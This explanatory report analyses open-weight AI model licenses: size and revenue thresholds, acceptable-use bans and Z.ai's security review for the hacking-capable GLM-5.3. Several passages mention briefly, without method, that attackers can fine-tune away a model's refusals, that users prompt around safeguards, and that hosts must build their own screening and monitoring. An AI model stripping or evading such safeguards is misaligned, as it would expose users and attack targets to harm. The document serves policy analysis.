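# Commercial License Tiers for Open-Weight AI Models and the Safety Duties of Large Deployers

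## What is an open-weight license, and why might it carry safety duties?

An open-weight license is the legal text that sets the terms for using an AI model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Many of these licenses let people use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. Some add terms for large companies, such as requiring cloud providers above a certain revenue to sign a contract before using the model, or forbidding certain uses. In August 2026, one developer also required the largest cloud companies to pass a security review. Whether such terms can make large companies act more safely depends on what happens to a model after publication and who can still monitor it.

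### What a download permits

A model's weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine the model's output for a given input. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes what happens when a developer publishes them. Anyone can customize the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). People can also run it on their own or rented machines without sending any data to the developer, and the developer can no longer control or monitor users. Removing the weights from a website does not undo this, because people who have copies can share them. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

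Customizing a model costs far less than training one, which helps attackers as well as ordinary businesses. An attacker can fine-tune a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can do this once and republish the modified model, which people with no technical ability can then download.

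An open-weight release offers less than an open-source release in two respects, the first of which is what the developer hands over. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists three main components of a model: the training data, the weights and the code. An open-weight release contains the weights. An open-source release adds the training code and either the data or a detailed account of it. The Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, cites Olmo, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched what the model memorized and forgot, which nobody could do with the weights alone.

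A model can also fail to qualify as open source because of its license. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that open-source licenses may not discriminate between fields of use. A license that bans military use therefore cannot qualify, however much the developer publishes, and a developer that wants to restrict what people do with its model has to give up the open-source label. Some developers do so openly; for instance, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with consistently calling its Kimi K3 model "open weight".

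### From developer to end user

Kimi K3 is a convenient example because it was a closed product for its first eleven days. The technology blog Interconnected reported that from July 16, 2026, customers could reach it only through Moonshot's own platform. On July 27, Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models.

A developer that sells a model only through its own service controls every user's access to it. It can screen requests, limit a customer's volume and close an account. It can also restrict who uses a model in the first place. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These controls are imperfect. NTIA noted that users of closed models also use prompts to get past safeguards, or fine-tune the models through the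 developer's own interface. But the developer can respond when it notices this.

The same control can shut out people with good reasons for access. After an attack on its infrastructure, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's newest Claude models because of government restrictions on AI for cybersecurity, The Stack reported. It turned to the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that nobody could switch off.

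After Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, its license still applied, but it could no longer observe anyone who ran the model elsewhere. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, so most people who want to use it will go through a host, a company that runs the model on its own hardware and sells access. Several licenses call this "Model as a Service". On the day of release, Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

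The host gains much of the control over a model's use that the developer gave up by publishing the weights. Customers have accounts with the host, their prompts and the model's answers pass through its machines, and it can filter, log or refuse requests. The developer may see none of this traffic. Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, offers models from many developers, and AWS's *Security*, a page of its technical documentation, states that those developers have no access to customers' prompts, outputs or service logs. When Amazon retains traffic to look for abuse, it keeps it for up to 30 days and does not share it with outside model providers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A developer can negotiate for more access, and the security research firm Securosis described an arrangement on Bedrock under which Anthropic receives the prompts and outputs for certain models and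 holds them for 30 days. Anthropic could ask for that because Amazon cannot offer a closed model without its consent. A developer that has already published its weights has much less bargaining power, and what it has comes from the license.

Hosts also set their own terms. Databricks, a data-software company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers from building competing models with them or removing proprietary notices. Both terms protect Moonshot's business and are unrelated to safety.

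The deployer is the company that uses the model in its own product or operations. It knows what the model is for, such as answering customers or sorting job applications. It also writes the model's standing instructions and hears the complaints. If it works through a host, the host sees the text, but the deployer has the context for it. If it runs the model on its own machines, nobody outside the company sees either. The law firm Cooley warns clients in *Unlocking the Weights* that such a company takes on responsibility for access controls, usage monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content and fixing vulnerabilities, often without anyone promising to cover its losses if the model causes harm.

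End users may not know which model is behind the product they are using. They control little beyond what they type, and they normally have no dealings with the developer. A user with enough hardware can skip the chain and download the weights.

Several companies can help prevent the same harm. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The developer can screen its training data, the host can remove models built for the purpose, and the application maker can add detection and a way for users to report abuse. Srikumar and colleagues also warn that when so many parties share responsibility, some of it may go unmet. Tse and colleagues conclude that once the weights are released, identity checks and usage monitoring shift to distribution platforms and deployers,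 and they call these the main remaining controls. A license is one way for the developer to get platforms and deployers to use these controls.

### Kinds of term and kinds of duty

Most open-weight models come with no such demands. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% used permissive open-source licenses, such as the short MIT license, which asks little more than that people keep the copyright notice. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Developers who want more than this use three kinds of term:

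- A *threshold clause* applies only above a stated number of users or amount of revenue. Under the license that Moonshot AI wrote for Kimi K3, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users must prominently display the model's name.
- An *acceptable-use clause* forbids listed uses. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, bars users of its M3 model from supporting "any military purpose".
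- A *separate agreement* is an individually negotiated contract, usually paid and confidential, that a company above a threshold must sign. Moonshot requires one from any company that runs a hosting business and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months.

These labels describe the form of a term, not whether it relates to safety. Kimi K3's license has two terms specifically for large companies, but its published text imposes no safety duty on those companies beyond a general requirement to obey the law. MiniMax's list of banned uses, by contrast, applies equally to students and large corporations.

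The most common safety duty is a prohibition, such as MiniMax's ban on exploiting minors. A license could also require a company to do something, such as run a content filter or report serious incidents to the developer, or to submit to a review. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, Z.ai's license for that model requires a host whose corporate group has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months to pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. Running a filter and passing a review are both affirmative safety duties, because a company must act to satisfy them.

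The distinction matters because each duty leaves different evidence. It is hard for an outsider to tell a company that obeys a ban on military use from one that quietly breaks it, because obeying the ban produces nothing to inspect. A filter is at least a working system that somebody could test. A review gives the developer information before the service opens, provided that the host comes forward and the review is serious.

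### When a duty is enforceable

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall published weights. The argument for putting safety duties into the license is that it is therefore the developer's last chance to bind the people who will use them. If a few large hosts and deployers serve a large share of those people, duties on these companies could protect many users without applying to researchers and small firms.

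Few people dispute the claim about irreversibility, but the claim about concentration has weaker support. NTIA observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, and Kimi K3's size is consistent with that. But size is becoming less of an obstacle. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on August 25, 2026, and noze found that by September 2 outsiders had posted compressed versions that a laboratory could run on its own hardware. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse from reckless use, which causes harm through misguided or uninformed decisions. License duties could plausibly reduce reckless use by identifiable companies with legal departments. No one expects a criminal with a private copy to obey the license, so the duties can help against deliberate misuse only indirectly, by getting those companies to monitor their customers.

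Safety duties in a license may not be enforceable, even against large companies. NTIA remarked that license restrictions "can be hard to enforce", and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) identifies the lack of downstream enforceability as the core limitation of licenses that ban harmful uses. A term that a judge would uphold may still change nothing if no one learns of the breach. In practice, a safety duty is enforceable if a breach can be detected, someone has the right and the motive to act on it, and the remedy changes what the company does.

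Compliance is much easier to check for some license terms than for others. Anyone can open an app and see whether it displays the name "Kimi K3", but hardly anyone can see whether a bank runs its internal copy of a model behind a filter. Chae and colleagues observe that open-weight developers often have no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with their models.

Srikumar and colleagues note that typically only the rightsholder or an agent it appoints can enforce a license, so a member of the public whom the model harms usually cannot. They add that someone may have to find a way to pay for enforcement. A developer also has less reason to enforce a safety clause than to collect a fee, because it gains little from suing a host that ignored the clause and may lose a company that distributes its model.

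The license's effect also depends on the remedy for breaking it. Losing permission to sell a popular model could hurt a host badly, if a court would order it, but a host might treat a modest payment as a routine business expense. The host can also stop offering the model. Srikumar and colleagues warn that restrictive licenses may push users toward more open alternatives, and so draw use and investment away from the safest models. If a host drops a model to avoid a security review and then serves a comparable one under the MIT license, its customers are no safer than before.

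## What do licenses ask of companies above a size threshold?

Z.ai's security review is unusual because most threshold clauses require a large company to ask permission, pay or display the model's name. The best-known early example is in the license for Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Since then, developers have changed what they measure and where they set the threshold.

### From 700 million users to $20 million

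Llama 2 was free for almost everyone. A company had to request a license from Meta only if its products and those of its affiliates (usually companies under the same ownership) together had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release. Meta could refuse the request. A start-up that reached 800 million users two years later did not have to make one. The clause therefore covered a small, fixed group of very large companies, many of them Meta's competitors.

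Other developers adopted similar terms with a lower threshold. Alibaba required commercial users of Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, to ask permission if their product had more than 100 million monthly users, but set no fixed date for the count. MiniMax used the same threshold for MiniMax-Text-01 in January 2025 but, like Meta, counted users at the release date, included affiliates, and reserved the right to grant or refuse a license in its "sole discretion".

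Counting users makes sense for a developer worried about rival consumer apps, but it works badly for hosts, which sell to other businesses and can earn a lot from a few thousand customers. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had already based its threshold on revenue. Under its July 2024 Community License, free use ends when a company and its affiliates together pass $1 million in annual revenue from any source.

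Terms then loosened for a while, which Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, credit to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had used a custom license for its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license. Many other developers, especially Chinese ones, followed in 2025 with MIT or Apache 2.0, a similarly permissive license that also covers patents. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, listed the notable Chinese releases of July 2025 and found only one nonstandard license, Kimi K2's.

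Even that license required little. It added one sentence to the MIT license, under which any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display "Kimi K2" prominently on its user interface. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licenses, reproduces the text as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* and lists it under "Permissive". Moonshot used the same sentence for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, changing only the model name.

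Mistral AI chose a much more restrictive license for Devstral 2, a coding model it released in December 2025. The license, which Willison quotes, grants no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. The restriction also covers modified versions from third parties. It counts the revenue of a user's employer, so on a literal reading an engineer at a large retailer could not use the model even for a weekend experiment.

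In 2026 MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba each attached a revenue test to a flagship model.

| Model | Released | What the license measures | What a company above the limit must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 700 million monthly users, company and affiliates, at release | Request a license |
| Stability AI models | July 2024 (license) | $1 million yearly revenue, company and affiliates | Obtain an enterprise license |
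| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 100 million monthly users of the product | Request a license |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 100 million monthly users, company and affiliates, at release | Request a license |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue, product only | Display the name |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | $20 million monthly revenue, whole company | Stop: the license grants no rights |
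| MiniMax M3 | 2026 | $20 million yearly revenue from the products that use the model | Obtain written authorization |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | $20 million revenue over 12 months, company and affiliates, if any of them runs a hosting business | Sign a separate agreement |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue, product only | Display the name |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | $50 million revenue over 12 months, for hosting and work-assistant businesses | Obtain a separate license |
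| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Display the name |

The licenses for four developers' models use a $20 million figure, but it rarely means the same thing. For example, a company might run a hosting business and have total revenue of $100 million a year, including $10 million from a product built on the model. It would be above the limit at which Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement, but below the limits for Kimi K2, Devstral 2 and MiniMax M3.

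### Reading the Kimi K3 license

Moonshot AI no longer calls its license "modified MIT". The main addition is a separate agreement, which a company needs if it meets two tests.

One test is whether the company or any affiliate runs a Model as a Service business. The license defines this as letting a third party run or fine-tune a language model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The standard case is a host that sells access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the model. The definition excludes end-user products in which the model's abilities are "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses". A harness is the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. The definition also excludes services that only pass requests to models hosted by someone else, which seems to describe a marketplace such as OpenRouter.

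The other test is whether revenue exceeds $20 million over "any consecutive 12 months", counting all the revenue of the company and its affiliates. A supermarket chain with a small AI hosting subsidiary would exceed the limit on grocery sales alone.

Neither test requires the revenue to come from Kimi K3 or the hosting business to offer it. A company that meets both tests must sign an agreement before using the model "for any commercial purpose". The supermarket chain would therefore need an agreement just to use Kimi K3 for the recipe assistant in its shopping app, even if its subsidiary hosts only other developers' models. The 12-month test also has no end date, so, read literally, it still covers a company whose revenue has since fallen below the limit.

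Published summaries tend to mention only one of the clause's two tests, which makes the clause seem broader than it is. Forkast's *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models* describes a duty on companies with more than $20 million in annual sales, which would include any mid-sized manufacturer that uses the model. Brand and Lambert describe a duty on those who run inference (running a trained model) or fine-tuning services, which would include hosts of any size.

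The license does not define "affiliates". If a large investor with a minority stake in a small host counts as an affiliate, the investor's revenue counts too, which could put the host above the size threshold. Brand and Lambert criticize the same omission in the GLM-5.3 license, whose Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines.

The duty to display the model's name has the same two limits as in Kimi K2's license. The revenue limit comes to $240 million a year, twelve times the limit for the separate agreement, and only the product's own revenue counts.

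Two exemptions lift both duties. The first covers internal use, which the license defines as use in which no third party receives the software, its outputs or its underlying capabilities. An insurer that uses Kimi K3 to summarize reports for its staff is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it uses the model to draft letters to policyholders, because they receive outputs. Even then, the insurer needs an agreement or has to display the name only if it meets the test for that duty.

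The second exemption covers anyone who uses the model through Moonshot's official products or its "certified inference partners". The license does not explain how a host becomes certified. The exemption gives large deployers a reason to buy from Moonshot or a partner, since they then do not have to show "Kimi K3" on screen.

The license is also unclear about whether a host's customers must display the name. It defines a licensee as a person "obtaining a copy of this software", and a customer who sends requests to a host never obtains a copy, so such a customer could argue that the duty never applied. But Moonshot exempts the customers of certified partners, which would have little point if no host's customers had the duty. Moonshot therefore presumably believes that the duty reaches other hosts' customers.

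### Four companies under three licenses

Alibaba's Qwen team published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on August 12, 2026, and describes the model as the first open release in its top "Max" class. According to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), a Model as a Service or "AI Work Assistant" business needs a separate license once its aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million in any consecutive 12 months. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* adds that very large users must credit the model, above the same two thresholds as in Moonshot's licenses. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports that internal use does not require the separate license. The license also exempts some single-purpose tools and tools unrelated to productivity.

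Alibaba uses the same category in the Qwen Community License 1.0, which it wrote for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The license defines an AI Work Assistant as an independent product "primarily designed for AI-assisted coding or office productivity". The definition excludes translation tools, shopping assistants, and AI features inside a product with another main purpose. The definition's two examples, Qoder and QwenWork, are Alibaba's own products.

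MiniMax's license for M3 gives free permission only for non-commercial use. Anyone who uses M3 in a commercial product must display "Built with MiniMax M3" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. If the products using the model earn more than $20 million a year, the company must also get written authorization in advance. If they earn less, it only has to email MiniMax once instead.

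Four imaginary companies show how far the results diverge. None has more than 100 million users, and the small host has no affiliates.

| Company | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | MiniMax M3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host with $19 million a year | No agreement | No separate license | One email, plus the label |
| Cloud group with $12 billion a year | Separate agreement | Separate license | Authorization if the products using M3 earn over $20 million a year, plus the label |
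| Coding assistant with $30 million a month | Display the name; probably no agreement | Separate license, and credit to the model | Authorization, plus the label |
| Bank using the model only internally | No agreement or display | No separate license | Unclear |

The small host can offer all three models without negotiating, but it would need an agreement with Moonshot for Kimi K3 if its revenue grew by little more than 5%. Its revenue could more than double before it reached Alibaba's limit. If the cloud group bought the host, the group's revenue would count under the Kimi K3 license from that day. MiniMax's test covers only the products that use M3, so its result would not change.

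The cloud group must negotiate with Moonshot and Alibaba even if it expects only a few thousand dollars from their models. Its position with MiniMax depends on what counts as a product. If the group sells access to dozens of models through one service, and that service earns more than $20 million a year, it needs authorization. If M3 counts as a product of its own and earns less, an email is enough. (The group's revenue also exceeds the $10 billion above which Z.ai requires its security review for GLM-5.3.)

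The licenses treat the coding assistant differently. Its users can type whatever they like, which gives them some control over the inputs, but the product looks much like the embedded harness that Moonshot excludes from its definition of Model as a Service. Moonshot's license therefore probably requires the company only to display "Kimi K3" on the screen. The company would have further obligations if it also sold API access to the model, because it would then be running a Model as a Service business with revenue of $360 million a year. Alibaba's AI Work Assistant category clearly covers the product, so the company needs a separate license from Alibaba whether or not it sells API access.

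The bank is exempt under the Kimi K3 license however large it is. The exemption would end if the bank let the model answer customers. The bank would then have to display the model's name if that banking service earned more than $20 million a month.

M3's license is harder for the bank's lawyers to interpret. MiniMax defines commercial use as anything "primarily intended for commercial advantage", including hosted use that supports a company's operations, with no exemption for internal use. Helping bank staff work faster plausibly fits that definition. But the rules on emails and authorization apply to commercial use "for your products or services", which may not describe a tool that only employees see. The bank could therefore fall outside the free permission and have no clear way to get a paid one. The safe course is to ask MiniMax in writing.

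### Other developers dropped their restrictions

While these three companies tightened their terms, Google and Meta loosened theirs. Brand and Lambert report that both switched to Apache 2.0 in 2026, which meant Meta dropped the threshold clause it had popularized. The switch also removed the lists of banned uses that came with both companies' earlier licenses. Competition is a likely reason for the switch. In April 2025, Willison wrote that Llama's license was becoming a liability because developers could choose comparable models with fewer restrictions.

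NVIDIA has moved to OpenMDW, a permissive license that the Linux Foundation published for AI models, but does not use it for every release. On August 27, 2026, it posted a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Max under its older Open Model Agreement (NVIDIA, 2026). Brand and Lambert do not include DeepSeek, whose move to the MIT license set the pattern for 2025, among the developers they describe as becoming more restrictive.

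Brand and Lambert see a division between Western developers and the leading Chinese ones. This is broadly right for 2026, but the Devstral 2 license from Mistral, a French company, is stricter toward large companies than any of the Chinese licenses. Some companies also license their small and large models differently. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a laptop, under Apache 2.0 two days after it published Qwen3.8-Max with restrictions. Mistral likewise released the small version of Devstral 2 under Apache 2.0. eWeek interprets Alibaba's choice as a way to attract developers with a free model and charge them when they grow and need the stronger one.

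However, a smaller model does not always have a looser license. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is far smaller than Qwen3.8-Max, but companies that host it or build work assistants on it need a separate license whatever their revenue. A two-person start-up could build a hosted coding or office assistant for free on Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's largest open-weight model, but would need permission to build it on Flash-Next. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* advises teams planning such an assistant to review the terms before deploying the model.

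Moonshot has not returned to a standard license since. In early November 2026 it released the weights of its new flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a license named after the model, so a company that has checked the Kimi K3 license has another to read before it upgrades.

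Business models explain much, but not all, of the division. Google and NVIDIA earn most of their money from advertising and chips, and free models can help both businesses. Moonshot and MiniMax sell access to their models, so any host that offers the same models competes with them directly. Alibaba restricts its best open-weight model even though it is a large cloud company with plenty of other revenue. According to Forkast, the license protects Alibaba's own hosting business from companies big enough to threaten it.

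### What the developer gets

The main benefit a developer can get from a threshold clause is money. Forkast, citing Reuters, reported that Moonshot's agreements for Kimi K3 give it up to 30% of revenue, and that Alibaba was still negotiating its own rate. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free"), a Chinese article from September 2026, concludes that open-source licenses are becoming a way to charge money. Alibaba also gives customers another reason to pay. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max handles only text and can process less of it at once, while the version on Alibaba's platform also accepts images and video.

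Clauses that require permission also let a developer turn a competitor away, as Meta could with Llama 2. The display clauses give developers free advertising. MiniMax's email requirement instead gives it a list of M3's commercial users, including the small ones, if companies comply. Any attempt to supervise those users would have to begin with such a list. But the email doesn't have to describe what the product does or who might be at risk from it.

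None of these thresholds requires a large company to test a model, filter its output or report an accident. Because a large company needs a signed agreement, Moonshot or Alibaba could add such duties during negotiations, an opportunity they would not have under the MIT license. Their published terms do not commit them to doing so.

The thresholds are also poorly suited to that purpose, because they measure how much a company competes with the developer, or how much it could pay, rather than how much harm it could do. A bank can use Kimi K3 internally to help decide who gets a loan, and the license exempts that use just as it exempts summarizing meeting notes. A small host can also process a large amount of text without ever having to contact Moonshot. Most hosts that Willison found on the day of Kimi K3's release charged $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $15 per million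 of output. At those prices, a host with $19 million in annual revenue from the model would process at least 1.2 trillion tokens a year.

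## Which licenses contain actual safety duties?

Most safety terms in open-weight licenses are acceptable-use clauses, which bind users of every size. Of the size thresholds described so far, only the one in Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3 triggers a safety duty, and it applies to a few very large hosts.

### What MiniMax M3's license forbids

MiniMax put M3's banned uses in an appendix to the license. Anyone who takes the license agrees not to "use, or allow others to use" the model to:

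- generate or spread content that the law prohibits;
- support any military purpose;
- exploit or harm minors, or try to;
- generate or spread false or misleading information "with the intent to cause harm";
- promote discrimination, hate speech or harmful behavior against people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability or immigration status.

The ban on illegal content mostly repeats companies' existing legal duties, but it also makes breaking the law a breach of the license. The military ban is much broader. It has no exception for harmless work, so an army hospital that used M3 to schedule appointments would arguably break it.

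The ban on false information is narrow because it depends on intent. An insurer does not break the ban if, through its carelessness, its chatbot wrongly tells customers that their policies cover flood damage. Yet harm caused by careless, identifiable companies is the kind that license duties have the best chance of reducing.

The appendix does not mention hacking, chemical weapons or biological weapons. A company that used M3 to write attack software would break the license only if the software counted as illegal content or fell under another ban, such as the one on military purposes.

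The words "allow others to use" in MiniMax's license come closest to a duty to supervise, but MiniMax does not define "allow." Suppose a host's customer uses M3 to write hate speech. On a strict reading, the host allows any use it fails to prevent, so in practice it needs a filter. On a looser reading, it allows only the uses it knows about, which gives it a reason not to monitor its customers.

### What a ban leaves out

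M3's list is short compared with others in the field. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models, and identified 127 distinct bans. Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each covered by 26 policies, followed by privacy, discrimination and harm to children, each covered by 21. Only seven policies explicitly mentioned weapons, and seven mentioned surveillance. All 30 banned illegal content.

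Some of the bans protected the developer's business. Sixteen developers forbade customers to use their models to build a competing service.

Developers that published their weights listed slightly more bans, averaging 24.5 against 20 for the others. Klyman suggests that an extra ban may burden these developers less because they often cannot enforce it against individual users. He also points out that the comparison leaves out many open developers because they had no policy. A long list is weak evidence that a developer's users behave more safely.

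A long list of banned uses can also prohibit useful work. Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned uses related to operating "heavy machinery", a term it didn't define, that risk death or injury. Klyman thinks Meta could plausibly claim a breach by a robotics company that uses the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. Testing the robot carefully would not exempt the company from the ban.

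Even a well-drafted ban on a harm does not specify how a company should prevent it. The MiniMax M3 license, for example, forbids companies from harming minors. A sensible company building a homework helper for teenagers on M3 would test how the model responds to a child who mentions self-harm, and filter out dangerous answers. After launch, it would monitor conversations for signs of trouble and report serious incidents to MiniMax, which could then warn others. The license requires none of this. A company that takes none of these precautions is as compliant on launch day as one that takes them all, and it remains so as long as no child is harmed. If a child is harmed, the company can still argue that it never used the model *to* harm anyone.

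Bans can also place responsibility on the wrong person. Klyman observes that it may be reasonable to hold users responsible for self-harm content if they spread it maliciously, but not if they are vulnerable and turn to the model for help. A duty to run a filter would instead fall on the company that operates the product.

Bans plausibly produce safeguards indirectly. Klyman expects most companies to comply with acceptable-use policies because violations create legal risk, and he thinks a policy can encourage responsible use even if the developer never enforces it. For example, a cautious legal department might read M3's appendix and insist on a filter.

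But the company would then choose the filter and decide how well it had to work. Klyman found little evidence that hosts and other platforms were using the available tools to enforce developers' policies. Differences among the policies were one obstacle. Amazon offered models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and several other developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories. Amazon would have needed several sets of filters to enforce them all.

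### Bans that require a precaution

A ban comes closer to an affirmative safety duty when it forbids a use unless the company takes a particular precaution. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, did not let customers automatically post its models' output on any public website where more than 100 people might see it, but they could post it if a person took part. AI21's main model was closed, but an open-weight developer could write the same rule into a license.

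A majority of the policies in Klyman's survey also prohibited machine-generated content without adequate disclosure of its origin, which in effect creates a duty to label. Klyman lists two open-weight models, StarCoder 2 and BLOOM, that use Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of licenses with a standard set of banned uses. The research groups behind both models prohibited automated posting online. That rule is simpler than AI21's, but it leaves a company no permitted way to automate posts.

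These rules are easier to check than a ban on harming minors because posts and labels are public. But an investigator who finds an unlabeled post may be unable to show that an AI model wrote it, let alone which one.

Some developers have described more demanding precautions, but outside the license. A model card is the description that a developer publishes alongside a model. Klyman quotes several:

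| Model | What the card advises | License |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Databricks' MPT-30B | No use with people "without further guardrails and user consent" | Apache 2.0 |
| Microsoft's Phi-2 | Evaluate before using it for production tasks | MIT |
| EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX 20B | No use with people without supervision | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta's MusicGen-Large | Evaluate and reduce risks before using it in an application | Creative Commons, non-commercial |

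M3's appendix lacks this kind of instruction, which tells a deployer to test the model, add guardrails or supervise it. But Klyman notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licenses do not generally refer to them. A bank that offered MPT-30B to customers without guardrails would have ignored Databricks' advice without breaking the license. The developers evidently knew which precautions they wanted but released the models under standard licenses that did not require them.

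### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai's security review came with GLM-5.3, a model that had become better at hacking than the company expected. Z.ai, the international brand of the Beijing company Zhipu, announced the model on August 14, 2026, but withheld the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safety and security controls. The company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

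The model scored much higher on hacking tests than GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. The figures below come from Z.ai's model card.

| Test | What the model must do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench | Develop attacks that use real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
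| ExploitGym, "2h" budget | Complete attack tasks, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 216 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Both GLM models have the same base, so all of the improvement came from further training. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, which helps people who repair software as well as people who attack it. The model improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them, and Z.ai wrote that its ability to exploit them "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models at exploiting flaws by a wide margin.

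A joint test of Kimi K3 by the US and UK AI safety institutes in July, described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, suggests that such scores may overstate the danger. The model failed to run code of its choice on the target system, the most severe outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. But Kimi K3 scores only 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's table, so its failure does not show that GLM-5.3 would fail too.

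The delay was short and left eleven to fourteen days for the extra work. noze dates the release of the weights to August 25, while KIberblick's German report *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) dates it to August 28. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, still regarded the delay as a milestone and called it the first case they knew of in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for releasing weights later.

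Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, and a skilled attacker can remove it by fine-tuning. Screening and monitoring run on the host's machines, so every new host has to build its own. Z.ai acknowledged at the announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

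Z.ai's license does not require hosts to install those two missing layers. According to noze, it follows the MIT license almost word for word, apart from one added condition. It has no list of banned uses, so it does not forbid a customer from using GLM-5.3 to break into a hospital's network, although doing so would be a crime.

### What the security review requires

The added condition requires hosts in groups with more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review before they use the model, or anything derived from it, "for any commercial purpose". The scope and method of the review "shall be reasonably determined by Z.AI". Brand and Lambert reproduce the two-sentence clause in full.

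The most basic uncertainty is what "security" means here. A security review of a cloud company often examines how well it keeps out intruders. That would do little to protect GLM-5.3's weights, since anyone can download them. A review that addressed the model's hacking ability would examine how the host checks customers' identities, which requests it blocks and how it responds when it notices an attack. Z.ai could choose either kind of review, or a much shallower one.

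The clause requires a company to "pass" a review but sets no standard for passing. Z.ai could have set a measurable test, such as the share of a published set of malicious requests that a host's filter must block. Without a standard, a host cannot prepare for the review, and outsiders cannot tell whether Z.ai treats hosts alike.

The word "reasonably" somewhat limits the scope and method of Z.ai's review. A host could object, for example, if Z.ai demanded the source code of its entire cloud platform. But the word doesn't apply to the verdict, and the clause provides no appeal for a company that fails.

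The clause also sets no deadline for Z.ai's review, and the host cannot use the model commercially until the review is finished. Z.ai also sells access to GLM-5.3, so it could profit from a delay, which is one reason to ask whether the clause serves partly a commercial purpose.

Once a host has passed the review, the clause imposes no further duties, such as later inspections or incident reports. The host could switch off its filter the next day without having to tell Z.ai. The clause also does not specify whether a host that passed with the original model needs another review for a fine-tuned version, which could behave very differently, particularly if fine-tuning weakens its refusals.

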